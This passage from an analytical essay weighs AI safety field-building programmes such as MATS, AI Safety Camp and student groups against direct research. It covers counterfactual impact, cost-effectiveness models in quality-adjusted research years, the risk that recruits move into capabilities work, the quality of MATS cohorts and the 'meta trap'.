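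The 2022 course took little staff time for this result. Two people spent two weeks reading applications, and another spent three months on logistics. Suppose that writing the curriculum, leading the discussions and everything else brought the total to three years of staff time. BlueDot would then have gained one extra person for about every two months of work. If the true number was two rather than 20, it would have gained one every 18 months, which is still twice the rate the recruiter in the earlier example needed to break even. The estimate of who would have joined anyway could therefore be far off without changing the conclusion. There is less room for error about replaceability, because some of these people may have taken jobs that others would have done nearly as well.

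### When several programmes count the same researcher

Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, told Bergal that the Harvard AI safety group was "probably fairly counterfactual" for him. He thought the same of a conversation with Buck Shlegeris at a retreat. He then worked at Redwood through MATS, and said that interning there was necessary for his present job. The student group, the retreat's organisers, MATS and Redwood could each honestly report that the field would have lost a researcher without them, but adding up their reports would count Kaufman four times.

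When a person needs several programmes to enter the field, each programme can claim credit for all of that person's later work. Suppose two students hear about AI safety from a university group, learn the basics on a course and get research experience on a fellowship. Both would have become software engineers if any one of the three had been missing. Each programme takes one organiser a year, and the students later do six researcher-years of work between them. Each organiser can claim a return of six to one, but the field used three years of organisers' time, so its return was two to one.

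Each figure is right for a different decision. An organiser deciding whether to run the course again should use six to one if she knows that the group and the fellowship will continue without her, because all six researcher-years then depend on her. A funder deciding whether to pay for all three programmes should use two to one. It would be wrong to add up the separate claims and conclude that the programmes created 18 researcher-years. Adding up the percentages in Coefficient Giving's survey would be the same mistake, since each respondent could name four influences.

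The sum can also be too low. If two courses are equally good and a student would have found either one, each has no counterfactual effect on her, because the other would have recruited her anyway. But if both closed, the field would lose her. This probably becomes more common as introductory courses multiply, and a funder who judged each course separately might wrongly cut them all.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

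A programme could measure how much it changes careers by admitting good applicants by lottery and following everyone in the lottery for a few years. Most organisers would hate to reject their favourite candidates at random. An easier method is to compare applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed out. Because selection is imprecise, the two groups are usually very similar, so a large difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme.

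Economists often use this method to study education. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) uses test-score cut-offs at all 35 public universities in Texas to compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out. Getting in made the typical applicant near the cut-off 12 percentage points more likely ever to complete a bachelor's degree, and eventually raised their earnings by 8%.

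AI safety programmes collect much of the data needed to estimate this. MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. It scored them and let the top 600 or so apply to individual mentors, who ranked their applicants. About 120 people received offers. Comparing applicants on either side of the sharp cutoff at 600 would be a poor test, because only one in five of the people above it got an offer, and probably fewer of those just above it. A better test would compare each mentor's lowest-ranked applicants who received offers with the highest-ranked who did not. MATS would then have to look up where both groups were working a year or two later, using a definition of success that it had fixed in advance.

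The main difficulty is the small number of borderline applicants. If 40% of narrowly rejected applicants and 60% of narrowly accepted ones ended up in AI safety, a simple comparison would need about 95 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. If only 50% of the accepted group did, it would need about 385 in each. One cohort cannot supply that many, so programmes would have to combine several years of records or pool their data.

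No AI safety training programme seems to have published a comparison that shows how much of its recruits' work would have happened anyway. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies, mostly from the more engaged and successful ones. It warns that the effects they credit to the programme are not "a controlled estimate".

Even a well-run comparison at the cut-off would have limits. It would measure only the effect on borderline applicants, and a programme may do much more, or much less, for its best ones. Some applicants who just missed out would go to another fellowship, so the result would show how much better MATS is than the next option, not what would happen if all such programmes closed.

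Comparing applicants on either side of the admission line could also make a programme look better than it is, because they may compete for the same jobs. When MATS asked its alumni how it had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill improves someone's work, while a résumé or reference helps her win a job. If the person she beats is the applicant who just missed a place at MATS, the comparison would show a large effect on both careers even though the research changed very little. To detect this, someone would have to put a version of Todd's question to employers each time they hired an alumnus, asking who came second and what would have happened to the work if the alumnus had turned the job down.

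## What do cost-effectiveness models say?

Nobody has measured how much research a training programme adds, but funders still have to choose between paying for programmes and paying researchers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety commissioned models that compare both on one scale. The models cover four programmes for students and three for professionals, including some the Center ran itself.

### What counts as a research year

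The models measure everything in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work done today by a research scientist who is of average ability in the machine-learning community and at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems cope with inputs designed to trick them.

Three weights adjust for other people and topics. The first, scientist-equivalence, depends on the job. A professor's year counts as 10, and an engineer's or PhD student's as 0.1. The second is ability relative to the average. The third is the relevance of the topic, which the Center sets at 10 for work on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) and roughly zero for much other AI research. The weights multiply, so a year on trojans by a scientist twice as able as average comes to 20 QARYs.

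A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the expected number without it. Subtracting the second number accounts for research that participants would have done anyway, although the amount is a guess. The calculation ignores replaceability, but this matters little if the runner-up for a participant's job would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. If both wanted the same safety job, the calculation overstates the benefit.

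### From a stipend to a research year

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) builds each student estimate in stages. One of the programmes has a budget of $50,000 and pays stipends to undergraduates who do safety research.

The first stage considers a deliberately simplified case. A student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and if she does, she works on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the programme she would have done nothing relevant, so the programme produces an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. Its total at this stage is 28 QARYs, which implies about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each.

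The modellers then replaced the 2% with estimates of how many students would pursue safety seriously, enter a leading doctoral programme and get a research job, and they weighted each job by its scientist-equivalence. This raised the total to 130 QARYs. Adding ability and relevance raised it to 900. Almost all of that increase came from relevance, because they assumed these students had about average ability. Finally, they allowed for low productivity early in a career, for people who leave AI, and for the lower value of later research, which cut the total to 17, or 340 per $1 million.

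The table shows the results for all seven programmes. The two rows marked as direct research describe hypothetical grants that move someone from an irrelevant topic to trojans.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Undergraduate summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Direct research: PhD student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
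| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Direct research: scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

Atlas comes last mainly because it was expensive. The first-stage figures imply about 110 participants, at some $80,000 each. Per participant, it yields a little over half as many QARYs as the stipends but costs about 40 times as much. It was a ten-day programme on rationality with only some AI safety content, so a measure that counts only technical safety research leaves out much of its purpose. Its organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, and the modellers say they leaned towards optimism to compensate.

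### How good is the researcher you could fund instead?

The modellers count one year of the scientist's time as 84 research years because they assume she is ten times as able as average and give her topic a relevance of 10. Multiplying these gives 100, and small reductions for productivity and for research done later in the year bring it down to 84. The PhD student gets the same two weights but counts as only a tenth of a scientist and is about half as productive as at her peak.

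The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is biased towards direct research. It assumes that the funded scientist is ten times better than average, while participants in the student programmes have ability weights of about 0.9 to 1.5. If she were average, funding her would produce about 17 QARYs per $1 million instead of 170, which is less than every student programme except Atlas. A funder can look at a scientist's past work before paying her, so it is reasonable to expect her to be better than average. Ten times better may be right for the best scientist a funder could support, but it seems too high for the least promising one they would fund.

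The figures can also help someone decide how to spend her own time. The student group's 50 QARYs equal about seven months of work on trojans by the exceptional scientist, or six years by an average one. If running the group took two years, then, leaving money aside, the average scientist would do more good by running it and the exceptional one by continuing her research.

A bias in the other direction probably matters more. The funded scientist's cost includes her pay, but the $50,000 cost of the stipends excludes the salaries that the students will need when they become researchers. A safety funder can reasonably ignore those salaries if a university or a company pays them, but the programme is much less of a bargain than it looks if the same funder will have to pay them.

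### How much less is later research worth?

The research discount rate is the share of its value that research loses with each year of delay. The modellers set it at 20%. A third-year undergraduate needs roughly eight years to finish a PhD, and a year of research done then is worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of a year done today. One year of research now is therefore worth about six years then.

Their reason is that new areas of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers face less competition and have more influence over the field's direction. They think mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, might now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. They consider even 30% plausible, and add that a higher rate would also make sense if powerful AI arrives early.

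Others think the most useful safety research needs more advanced models, which would make later work more valuable. Someone who thinks research gains 20% in value each year would accept 0.23 of a research year eight years from now in exchange for one today. The exchange rates under the two views differ by a factor of about 26.

The 20% annual discount rate accounts for most of that last drop from 900 QARYs to 17. At that rate, an endless career that begins today is worth only five years of present research, and one that begins in eight years is worth 0.84 of a year. This stage reduces the QARYs from all three professional programmes by a factor of about 14, those from the stipends by about 50, and those from Atlas, which has the youngest participants, by about 70. The professional programmes lose the least because their participants are already doing research. The stipends yield more than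 three times as many QARYs per dollar as the Trojan Detection Challenge before this stage, but slightly fewer after it.

If research gains enough value with each year of delay, the stipends outperform the other six programmes, even the NeurIPS social. At very high discount rates, the student group overtakes the stipends because some of its members are PhD students who will produce research soon. The same reasoning supports recruiting experienced people.

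The choice between students and direct research is just as sensitive to the discount rate. At 30%, a career that begins in eight years is worth 0.19 of a year of work today, less than a quarter of its value at 20%. If all the stipend students' research began that late, the stipends' result would fall from 340 to about 80 QARYs per $1 million, well below that of the exceptional scientist. The actual fall would be smaller because some students would start sooner, but two rates that the modellers find plausible could still lead to opposite conclusions.

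A rate of 20% is defensible for the next few years because it is close to McAleese's estimate of 21% annual growth in technical staff. It makes less sense over sixty years, because the argument depends on exponential growth, and growth will slow. The opposite view, that research gains 20% in value every year, also becomes absurd over a whole career. It would make a 30-year career that began in eight years worth about 5,000 years of research today.

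### Where the inputs came from

Most of the inputs are guesses. According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, people supplied most of them "following a short moment of thought", and the modellers then adjusted them for consistency and to reconcile the Center's views with those of outside practitioners. One reader asked which inputs came from evidence such as feedback surveys and which came from the Center's opinions, which is hard to tell from the published results. The distinction matters most for relevance, where the modellers concede that switching between two plausible views could change a programme's benefit a thousandfold.

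A hypothetical prize shows how much the relevance weight can change the estimate. The modellers took the Trojan Detection Challenge, cut its awards by $15,000 and changed its topic to power aversion (making AI systems less inclined to seek power), which they give a relevance of 100. The estimate rose from 390 to 9,900 QARYs per $1 million. A funder who thinks trojans matter as much as power aversion would see hardly any of that gain.

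The NeurIPS social has the best estimated cost-effectiveness, but perhaps the weakest evidence. It cost about $15 per attendee, counting anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes, and its 150 QARYs come to roughly half a research year each. A reader who examined the code found that it assumed the average attendee's research became 25% more relevant to safety, which the reader thought surprising for one evening. The absolute change is small, from about 0.21 to 0.26 on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1, but in the models it lasts for many years and each professor counts as ten scientists.

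Dividing by such a small cost also greatly magnifies any error. Spending $1 million would require about 190 socials, and the 190th is unlikely to do as much good as the first. The modellers expect workshops and prizes to scale better than socials, and would spread a large budget across several kinds of programme. The figure of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million is better understood as 150 QARYs for $5,200, if the guess about relevance is right.

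Another reader found that the ability weights in the published code were all set to one, and asked where the funded scientist's tenfold ability came from. The result of 84 requires that tenfold weight, and the modellers had confirmed it in the discussion, so presumably they applied it somewhere else. But it is awkward that an outsider couldn't find it, because it determines whether direct research beats most of the student programmes.

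The models also assign no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so a fellowship that places people in government would score close to zero however well it did. The models can inform a choice between technical research and training technical researchers, but they are no use for judging field-building in AI policy.

### What AI Safety Camp paid for a new researcher

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Arb Research, whose directors are alumni of the camp. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) examines how much the camp spends for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, which is a simpler question than the Center's.

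Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people who had attended three online camps. Twenty-one had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Holton and Yagudin excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If nobody who skipped the survey would have said the same, the share is four of 249, or 1.6%.

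They settled on 5 to 10% of participants becoming new researchers, with 70% confidence. A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, so each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. At the survey's 1.6%, the range would be about $38,000 to $188,000. For comparison, they estimated that a year of an existing researcher's work cost $80,000, based on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many independent researchers.

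Holton tried converting the result into QARYs, and estimated that the camp would produce 333 per $1 million if each recruit cost $30,000 and did ten years of work. A reader pointed out that a recruit can't count for ten years at a 20% discount rate, under which even an endless career is worth five, and that many recruits would be engineers, who count for little. Holton revised the figure to about 75, and said that a three-year delay before recruits started work would halve it.

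This figure is not directly comparable with those in the Center's table, because it includes no weight for relevance. It would be ten times higher if the recruits worked on trojans. A fairer comparison is with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, which bought about 12.5 researcher-years per $1 million. The camp does three to six times better than those grants. But if only 1.6% of participants change careers and a camp costs $300,000, it produces about 12 QARYs per $1 million with no delay, or 6 with a three-year delay, so it roughly matches the grants at best.

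I find the favourable end more believable than the 1.6%, which assumes that the camp had no effect on the roughly 225 people who did not reply. But eight people is a small number, and some of them might have found the field without the camp. Holton and Yagudin also did not try to judge the quality of the research.

The value of training a new researcher at a camp depends partly on who pays her salary afterwards. If a university, government or company does, the safety funder pays only for the camp. If the safety funder does, she competes with existing researchers for the same money, and adds only the difference in value between her project and the one that loses its grant. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, objected to comparing the cost of training researchers with the cost of funding them, because a field cannot fund good researchers whom nobody has trained. He thought the tightest constraint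 was mentorship rather than money.

### Has anything replaced the 2023 models?

No public model since 2023 seems to compare AI safety programmes with direct research in as much detail. Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* and found only one had published a full cost per outcome. ML4Good, which runs training camps and was not among the 17, responded by publishing its own assessment, with a cost per outcome and a survey response rate. Kidd said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but had never released the results.

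Funders' public statements about field-building are favourable but not detailed. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Hazell called the cost-effectiveness of these programmes "often excellent" because three months of a fellow's salary is cheap if it changes a career, but he gave no calculation. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes about $13 million in grants to career programmes across many causes. The funder judged many of them by the number of high-impact career changes per unit of budget. It estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit, but called its estimates early and uncertain. Most of these programmes have little to do with AI safety, and a count of career changes doesn't show whether the same money would have done more good as research grants.

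Results per dollar may also matter less than they did in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Coefficient Giving plans to spend over $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, up from just over $400 million the year before. If money is plentiful and mentors are scarce, a model should count the research that mentors give up to take part. Mentors' time may be the most valuable resource MATS uses, but it would not appear in the programme's budget because MATS does not pay them.

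## What if recruits work on the wrong things?

The estimates so far treat a recruit's research as a gain. But a recruiter doesn't control what her recruits do. Some may go into capabilities research and make the problem worse, and others may spend years on safety topics that hardly matter.

### Recruits who join capabilities research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, used to recruit at workshops for computer scientists called AIRCS. Someone who helped there between 2018 and 2020 later said that the participant they had most obviously influenced seemed uninterested in AI safety when they first talked, but had decided by the end to work on it. A few months later, that participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and stayed there.

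The helper still thinks the workshops probably did more good than harm, but calls recruiting a high-leverage bet made with little information. A few hours of conversation can redirect decades of someone's work, even though the recruiter hardly knows the person and has almost no say in what they do next. People who change their plans after one conversation may also be unusually easy to confuse.

One story can't show how often this happens, and replaceability limits the damage. If OpenAI's next candidate was nearly as good, the workshop barely sped up OpenAI's research. The harm is greatest when a programme brings in someone from outside AI, as AIRCS did here. MATS argued in 2023 that it rarely brings in such people, because its typical fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject and would probably have worked in AI anyway. It also paid much less than an industry internship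 and required applicants to engage with hard questions about AI safety, partly to deter people with other motives.

### How many capabilities researchers cancel out one safety researcher?

Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so some defenders of field-building argue that even an equal split of newcomers would help. One of them, commenting on Bergal's post, imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If MATS sends 500 people to each side, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio falls to 7 to 1. The commenter thought an equal split was a very pessimistic assumption about MATS.

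This test is too easy to pass. A programme that sent 800 people into capabilities and only 200 into safety would also improve the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers, to 9 to 1. But if those 800 people bring dangerous AI closer, all 1,200 safety researchers have less time to prepare for it.

The argument also assumes that all researchers contribute equally. Suppose AI companies hire the most capable graduates, so that each of the 500 who join them does as much as five ordinary capabilities researchers, while each of the 500 who go into safety does half as much as an existing safety researcher. The totals are then equivalent to 12,500 ordinary capabilities researchers and 1,250 existing safety researchers, and the ratio is back at 10 to 1.

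Ryan Kidd of MATS has proposed different weights. In 2023 he thought one additional typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did things like image generation and safety had more easy problems left. He has since raised the break-even point to about 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, though he thinks 10 isn't crazy. He also reports that MATS alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job.

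Kidd's weights are guesses, but at eight to one in favor of safety over capabilities, recruiting can still be worthwhile under much harsher weights. In the earlier example, a researcher gave up one year of her own work and gained six researcher-years from her recruits. If one in nine of those years went to capabilities, and each did as much harm as a safety year does good, she would still gain the equivalent of about 4.7 safety years. A capabilities year would have to do 6.5 times as much harm as a safety year does good to reduce her gain to the one year she gave up.

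### Where MATS alumni work

MATS's published figures neither confirm nor rule out the ratio of eight to one. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and that 75% of alumni now work in alignment, transparency and security, but it gives no figure for capabilities research. At eight to one, about 9% of alumni, or nearly 60 people, would work on capabilities. Even if every alumnus outside the 75% did, the ratio would still be three to one.

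The 75% is lower than the 80% that MATS used to report, but this may not be a decline. According to one of its notices, MATS based the 80% only on alumni who graduated before 2025, and they have had more time to find jobs.

Other figures suggest that fewer alumni work on capabilities. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. Two more people reported capabilities work too late to be included in the statistics. Of these three, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, one combined pretraining with alignment work there, and one was at an incubator working on startups meant to improve safety. But fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who had left safety may have been less likely to respond.

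In late 2025 Kidd estimated that about 2% of alumni worked on capabilities at frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced models. This could be consistent with 9% if most of the others work on capabilities elsewhere, but no public breakdown seems to exist. MATS's 2025 alumni survey doesn't settle this. Its published table implies that about 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and about 80% at a frontier lab. Both could be true only if most respondents did safety work at frontier labs, but Kidd estimated that just 22% of all alumni had safety jobs at for-profit companies of any kind.

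People also disagree about whether those jobs should count as safety work. Some critics think safety teams mainly make AI companies look responsible. If all 22% counted as capabilities researchers, Kidd's figures from late 2025 would give a ratio of about 2.4 to one. That count is too harsh, since the 22% includes people at companies that only do safety work, but the ratio depends heavily on the definition. Kidd points out that OpenAI had a better reputation among safety researchers when AIRCS was running, and that some companies his alumni join today may look just as bad later.

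### Recruits who settle on easier problems

A recruit can also stay in AI safety and achieve little. In late 2025, Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that people who start organisations multiply the field's efforts. One critic replied that such multiplier effects are easy to overestimate, because people tend to drift from the hard problem to an easier one that turns out to be useless. He thought this had happened to MATS, and accused it of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment.

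Kidd answered that the charge was about two mentors. He thought both did important research and called the decision tough. MATS had based it on advice from a selection committee and feedback from earlier fellows. One of the two had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a trainee researcher. MATS also couldn't take everyone. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows, and MATS expected to accept only 80.

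The critic accepted Kidd's account of which mentors he meant and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered. But he thinks that most of the field has its priorities wrong and that a committee drawn from it would repeat the mistake. No alumni survey can settle this disagreement, because it is about which research matters. It could easily outweigh everything else in the multiplier argument, as the relevance weight could in the Center for AI Safety's models.

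Fellows may drift towards easier problems because they have about three months to produce something that will impress an employer. One mentor who visited a MATS poster session thought a large majority of the projects were shallow. He explained that even when mentors want careful thinking, a fellow's career gains more from a project that other people can easily assess. He has since started choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking.

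Programmes can also correct the mix of topics their recruits work on. A former MATS fellow recalls that between a third and a half of projects in the fifth cohort were in mechanistic interpretability. He feared that able engineers were deferring to a few senior researchers about its value. MATS later became less concentrated in that field, which raised his opinion of the programme.

### Are later MATS cohorts better or worse?

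In the same discussion, Kidd wrote that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought it obvious that the typical participant had become worse over the last few cohorts. He said that half the participants finished the programme unable to really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence.

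Kidd disputed that, citing his own experience and some statistics. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who finished every stage of the application. Its acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% to 27%. He also said that job placements, mentors' ratings of fellows and scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, had consistently improved.

A falling acceptance rate shows that more people want to get in, which was part of Habryka's complaint. He argued that MATS now attracts people who want some of the best-paid jobs in the world, and that its selection methods reward those who learn to look like good applicants. He suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted machine-learning skill above all. Kidd agreed with this explanation but thought the change was good.

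The ratings do not clearly support either of them. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the following results for four recent cohorts.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The quality of MATS cohorts shows no steady rise or fall. The latest cohort did best, but MATS measured the cohorts in different ways, so the improvement may not be real. Holding quality steady while taking more people would still be an achievement, according to the analysis. But the analysis starts at the sixth cohort, so it can't show whether the earliest fellows were better.

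Each rating averages scores for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The last two are close to what Habryka thinks has declined. But MATS (2026) found that mentors tend to score a fellow similarly on all four, so a single overall impression explains 60 to 70% of the variation. A mentor who is impressed by a fellow's experiments may also give her a high mark for understanding AI risk.

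In the same analysis, CodeSignal scores across three cohorts predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because the people admitted had similar scores, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Still, the rising CodeSignal scores Kidd cites are weak evidence that fellows have become better researchers.

Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had gone down slightly, because fewer people in the eighth greatly impressed him, though the fourth also had more very incompetent people. Most fellows in the eighth were very concerned about existential risk, but some seemed never to have thought about it. If a few exceptional people do most of the valuable research, the early cohorts could have achieved more despite being worse on average.

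He also suggested making people answer basic questions about AI risk without the internet or a language model. MATS could give such a test at the end of each programme to check Habryka's claim about half the fellows. One view in these discussions is that people who don't care about the risk can still do useful work, such as building research tools, and that seems right while they are in the programme. Once they leave, MATS has no authority over them, and they have less reason than other fellows to turn down a better-paid capabilities job.

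### Did concern about AI risk create the leading AI companies?

Habryka also asked Kidd whether the central examples of AI safety founders weren't the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Concern about the dangers of advanced AI helped motivate the founders of all three companies, which went on to build some of the most powerful systems. A commenter on Bergal's post argued that if these companies count as results of field-building, it has probably done far more harm than good so far, but wasn't sure that they should count.

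Habryka found that conclusion plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone counting all the harm that followed from early work on AI risk should also count all the benefits. The movement has a long public record of worrying about the problem for altruistic reasons, and it is one of the few places people turn to for advice on what to do about AI. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. Another reply was that the companies had not sped up the arrival of powerful AI enough to matter much, and that without the movement the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them.

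Counting both sides equally broadly is fair, but it doesn't show which is larger. Nobody in the exchange estimated how many years sooner powerful AI will arrive because of these companies, or how much better prepared anyone is. Kidd instead compared the number of organisations on each side. He knew of two startups from the AI safety community, Mechanize and Calaveras, that make training data or environments for AI developers, and about 150 organisations that promote safety. This comparison has the same flaw as the ratio of researchers, because one frontier company could do more harm than all 150 do good. Kidd accepts that a new frontier company would be an exception to his view that startups seldom do much harm.

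The history is also a poor guide to the next recruit's effect. AI now attracts so much money and talent that one more person is much less likely to speed it up noticeably than a founder was in 2010 or 2015. But a survey of alumni jobs would not reveal a small chance of very large harm. Habryka's rough test, which a recruiter can apply in advance, is whether a programme puts people where their incentives favour helping others understand what is happening, or where they favour building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves.

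### Does direct research carry the same risks?

Research can go wrong in the same ways. The AIRCS helper's favourite example of someone whose work had opposite effects was the chemist Fritz Haber, whose discoveries led to both cheap fertiliser and chemical weapons. A recent paper featured on the MATS website presents a way to recover the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers told the companies and proposed fixes, but the method could also help a competitor copy a model. Some people also worry that techniques for making present systems behave well will speed up deployment but fail on much more capable ones.

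A researcher can stop her own work if it looks harmful, but a recruiter usually can't stop her recruits. Carey points out that recruits seldom follow when their recruiter changes her mind. However, several recruits may choose different topics, so one mistaken judgement is less likely to waste all their work.

If much of the field's research is useless, that alone doesn't favour doing research oneself. Suppose half of all safety research achieves nothing, including half of the recruiter's own. In the earlier example, she then gives up only half a year of useful research by recruiting. If one-ninth of her recruits' six years still goes to capabilities work, recruiting does more good than her own research would, unless a year of capabilities work does more than about three times as much harm as a useful year of safety research does good.

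The case for field-building is weaker for someone who thinks that most of the field is working on the wrong problems and that she is not. Her recruits will learn from other mentors and apply for jobs that other people have designed, so most will probably end up doing research that she considers useless. If she is right about the field, she should probably do the research herself, or recruit only the few people she can supervise.

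## What is the meta trap, and has AI safety fallen into it?

Even if recruits choose the right problems, a movement can put so much effort into growing that it neglects the work that growth was meant to support. In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), a Vox article about an effective altruism conference, the journalist Dylan Matthews complained that the movement was drifting from global poverty towards AI. He also warned that meta-charity, which raises money or recruits people for other charities, could create a movement "really good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at actually helping people".

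Later that month Peter Hurford, who now goes by Peter Wildeford, named this danger the meta trap in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it* (Wildeford, 2015). He agreed that meta work, which has an effect only through other people's later work, can do more good than direct work, and he gave money to such projects himself. But he saw five ways they could go wrong.

### Wildeford's five traps

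His first worry was that meta work may achieve nothing. He imagined a donor who pays someone to find volunteer mentors. The mentors advise new student groups, the groups bring students into effective altruism, and the students take well-paid jobs and donate to the charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends. He admitted that this sounds a bit silly, but he had funded a version of it. The employee might be bad at finding mentors, the mentors might advise the groups no better than the employee would have, and the groups might never start or might raise very little.

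Wildeford compared this with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, each step added to a plan can make it sound more convincing, even though it makes success less likely.

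Suppose a plan has four steps, and each has a 70% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked.

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

The whole plan has a 24% chance of success, but it may still be a good bet. An extra step with a 70% chance of working is worth adding if it multiplies the good done by more than about 1.43. If each of the four steps doubled the good done, success would do 16 times as much good as direct work that was sure to succeed, and the plan would do 3.8 times as much on average. Wildeford accepted that long plans can have high expected value, but he was nervous that the risk might grow faster than the benefit as people added steps. Small errors in estimating each step's chances also build up. Someone who put each step at 90% instead of 70% would give the plan a 66% chance, nearly three times too high.

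He also feared that recruiters would end up recruiting only more recruiters. At college he had joked about an imaginary society like this, called Club Club, which existed only to find new members.

Another danger was that donors would support meta work to avoid deciding which problem matters most. Wildeford said he had done this himself. He thought it deprived donors of a chance to learn about the problems and deprived the movement of a useful argument.

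A movement also has to decide when to switch from meta work to direct work. Abraham Lincoln supposedly said that if he had six hours to chop down a tree, he would spend the first four sharpening his axe. But a movement doesn't know how much time it has, and if it spends all of it preparing, it will never do the direct work. Wildeford's last point was that good direct work may attract people better than marketing does, as GiveWell's research had.

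Wildeford proposed that people examine a plan more closely the further it is from any result, and that more of them keep a substantial stake in direct work. He aimed to give half his donations to meta projects and half to GiveWell's top charities. He quoted Jeff Kaufman, who also tried to split his efforts equally and doubted that anyone could turn a movement built for growth into one built for helping. Wildeford did not think effective altruism was in the trap yet.

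### Did the arguments show that there was too much meta work?

Many readers of Wildeford's post concluded that the movement was spending too much on growth, and some cited the post as a reason not to fund meta-charities. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that the post did not show this. He argued that everyone already agreed a movement should not spend everything on growth. The important questions, in his view, were how much the movement was spending and whether that was too much, and Wildeford had not tried to answer them.

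In a comment on Wildeford's post, Todd put meta work's share at less than 5%. In 2014 donors gave about $40 million on GiveWell's recommendations, while meta work received only a couple of million, so an equal split would have required a huge increase in meta work. Todd guessed that the ideal share was 10 to 20%, so he wanted more meta work, though not as much as Wildeford did.

Wildeford called this a fair criticism. He said he had been advising readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, whom he thought much keener on meta work than other donors. Todd thought the forum's enthusiasm was misleading, because people who like building a movement are the most likely to spend time talking to its members.

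Todd was right about the logic, but his 5% depends on whose donations one counts. Much of the $40 million came from people who had little else to do with effective altruism. One reader looked at a 2014 survey of people who identified with the movement and found that about a fifth of the donations they listed were to meta organisations.

Another commenter said that Harvard's effective altruism group sometimes struggled to find anything to do besides talks and outreach, because useful direct work is hard for students. A movement could therefore spend 5% of its money but most of its volunteers' hours on growth. The share of hours is more relevant to someone choosing between recruiting and research, but nobody in the discussion had that figure.

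### The traps that Shah added

Rohin Shah, who later became an AI safety researcher, extended the list while he was running a student group and helping to coordinate others. In *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, Shah (2016) thought most meta-charities deserved more money than they had, but he feared that donors would eventually give them too much by taking their reported returns at face value.

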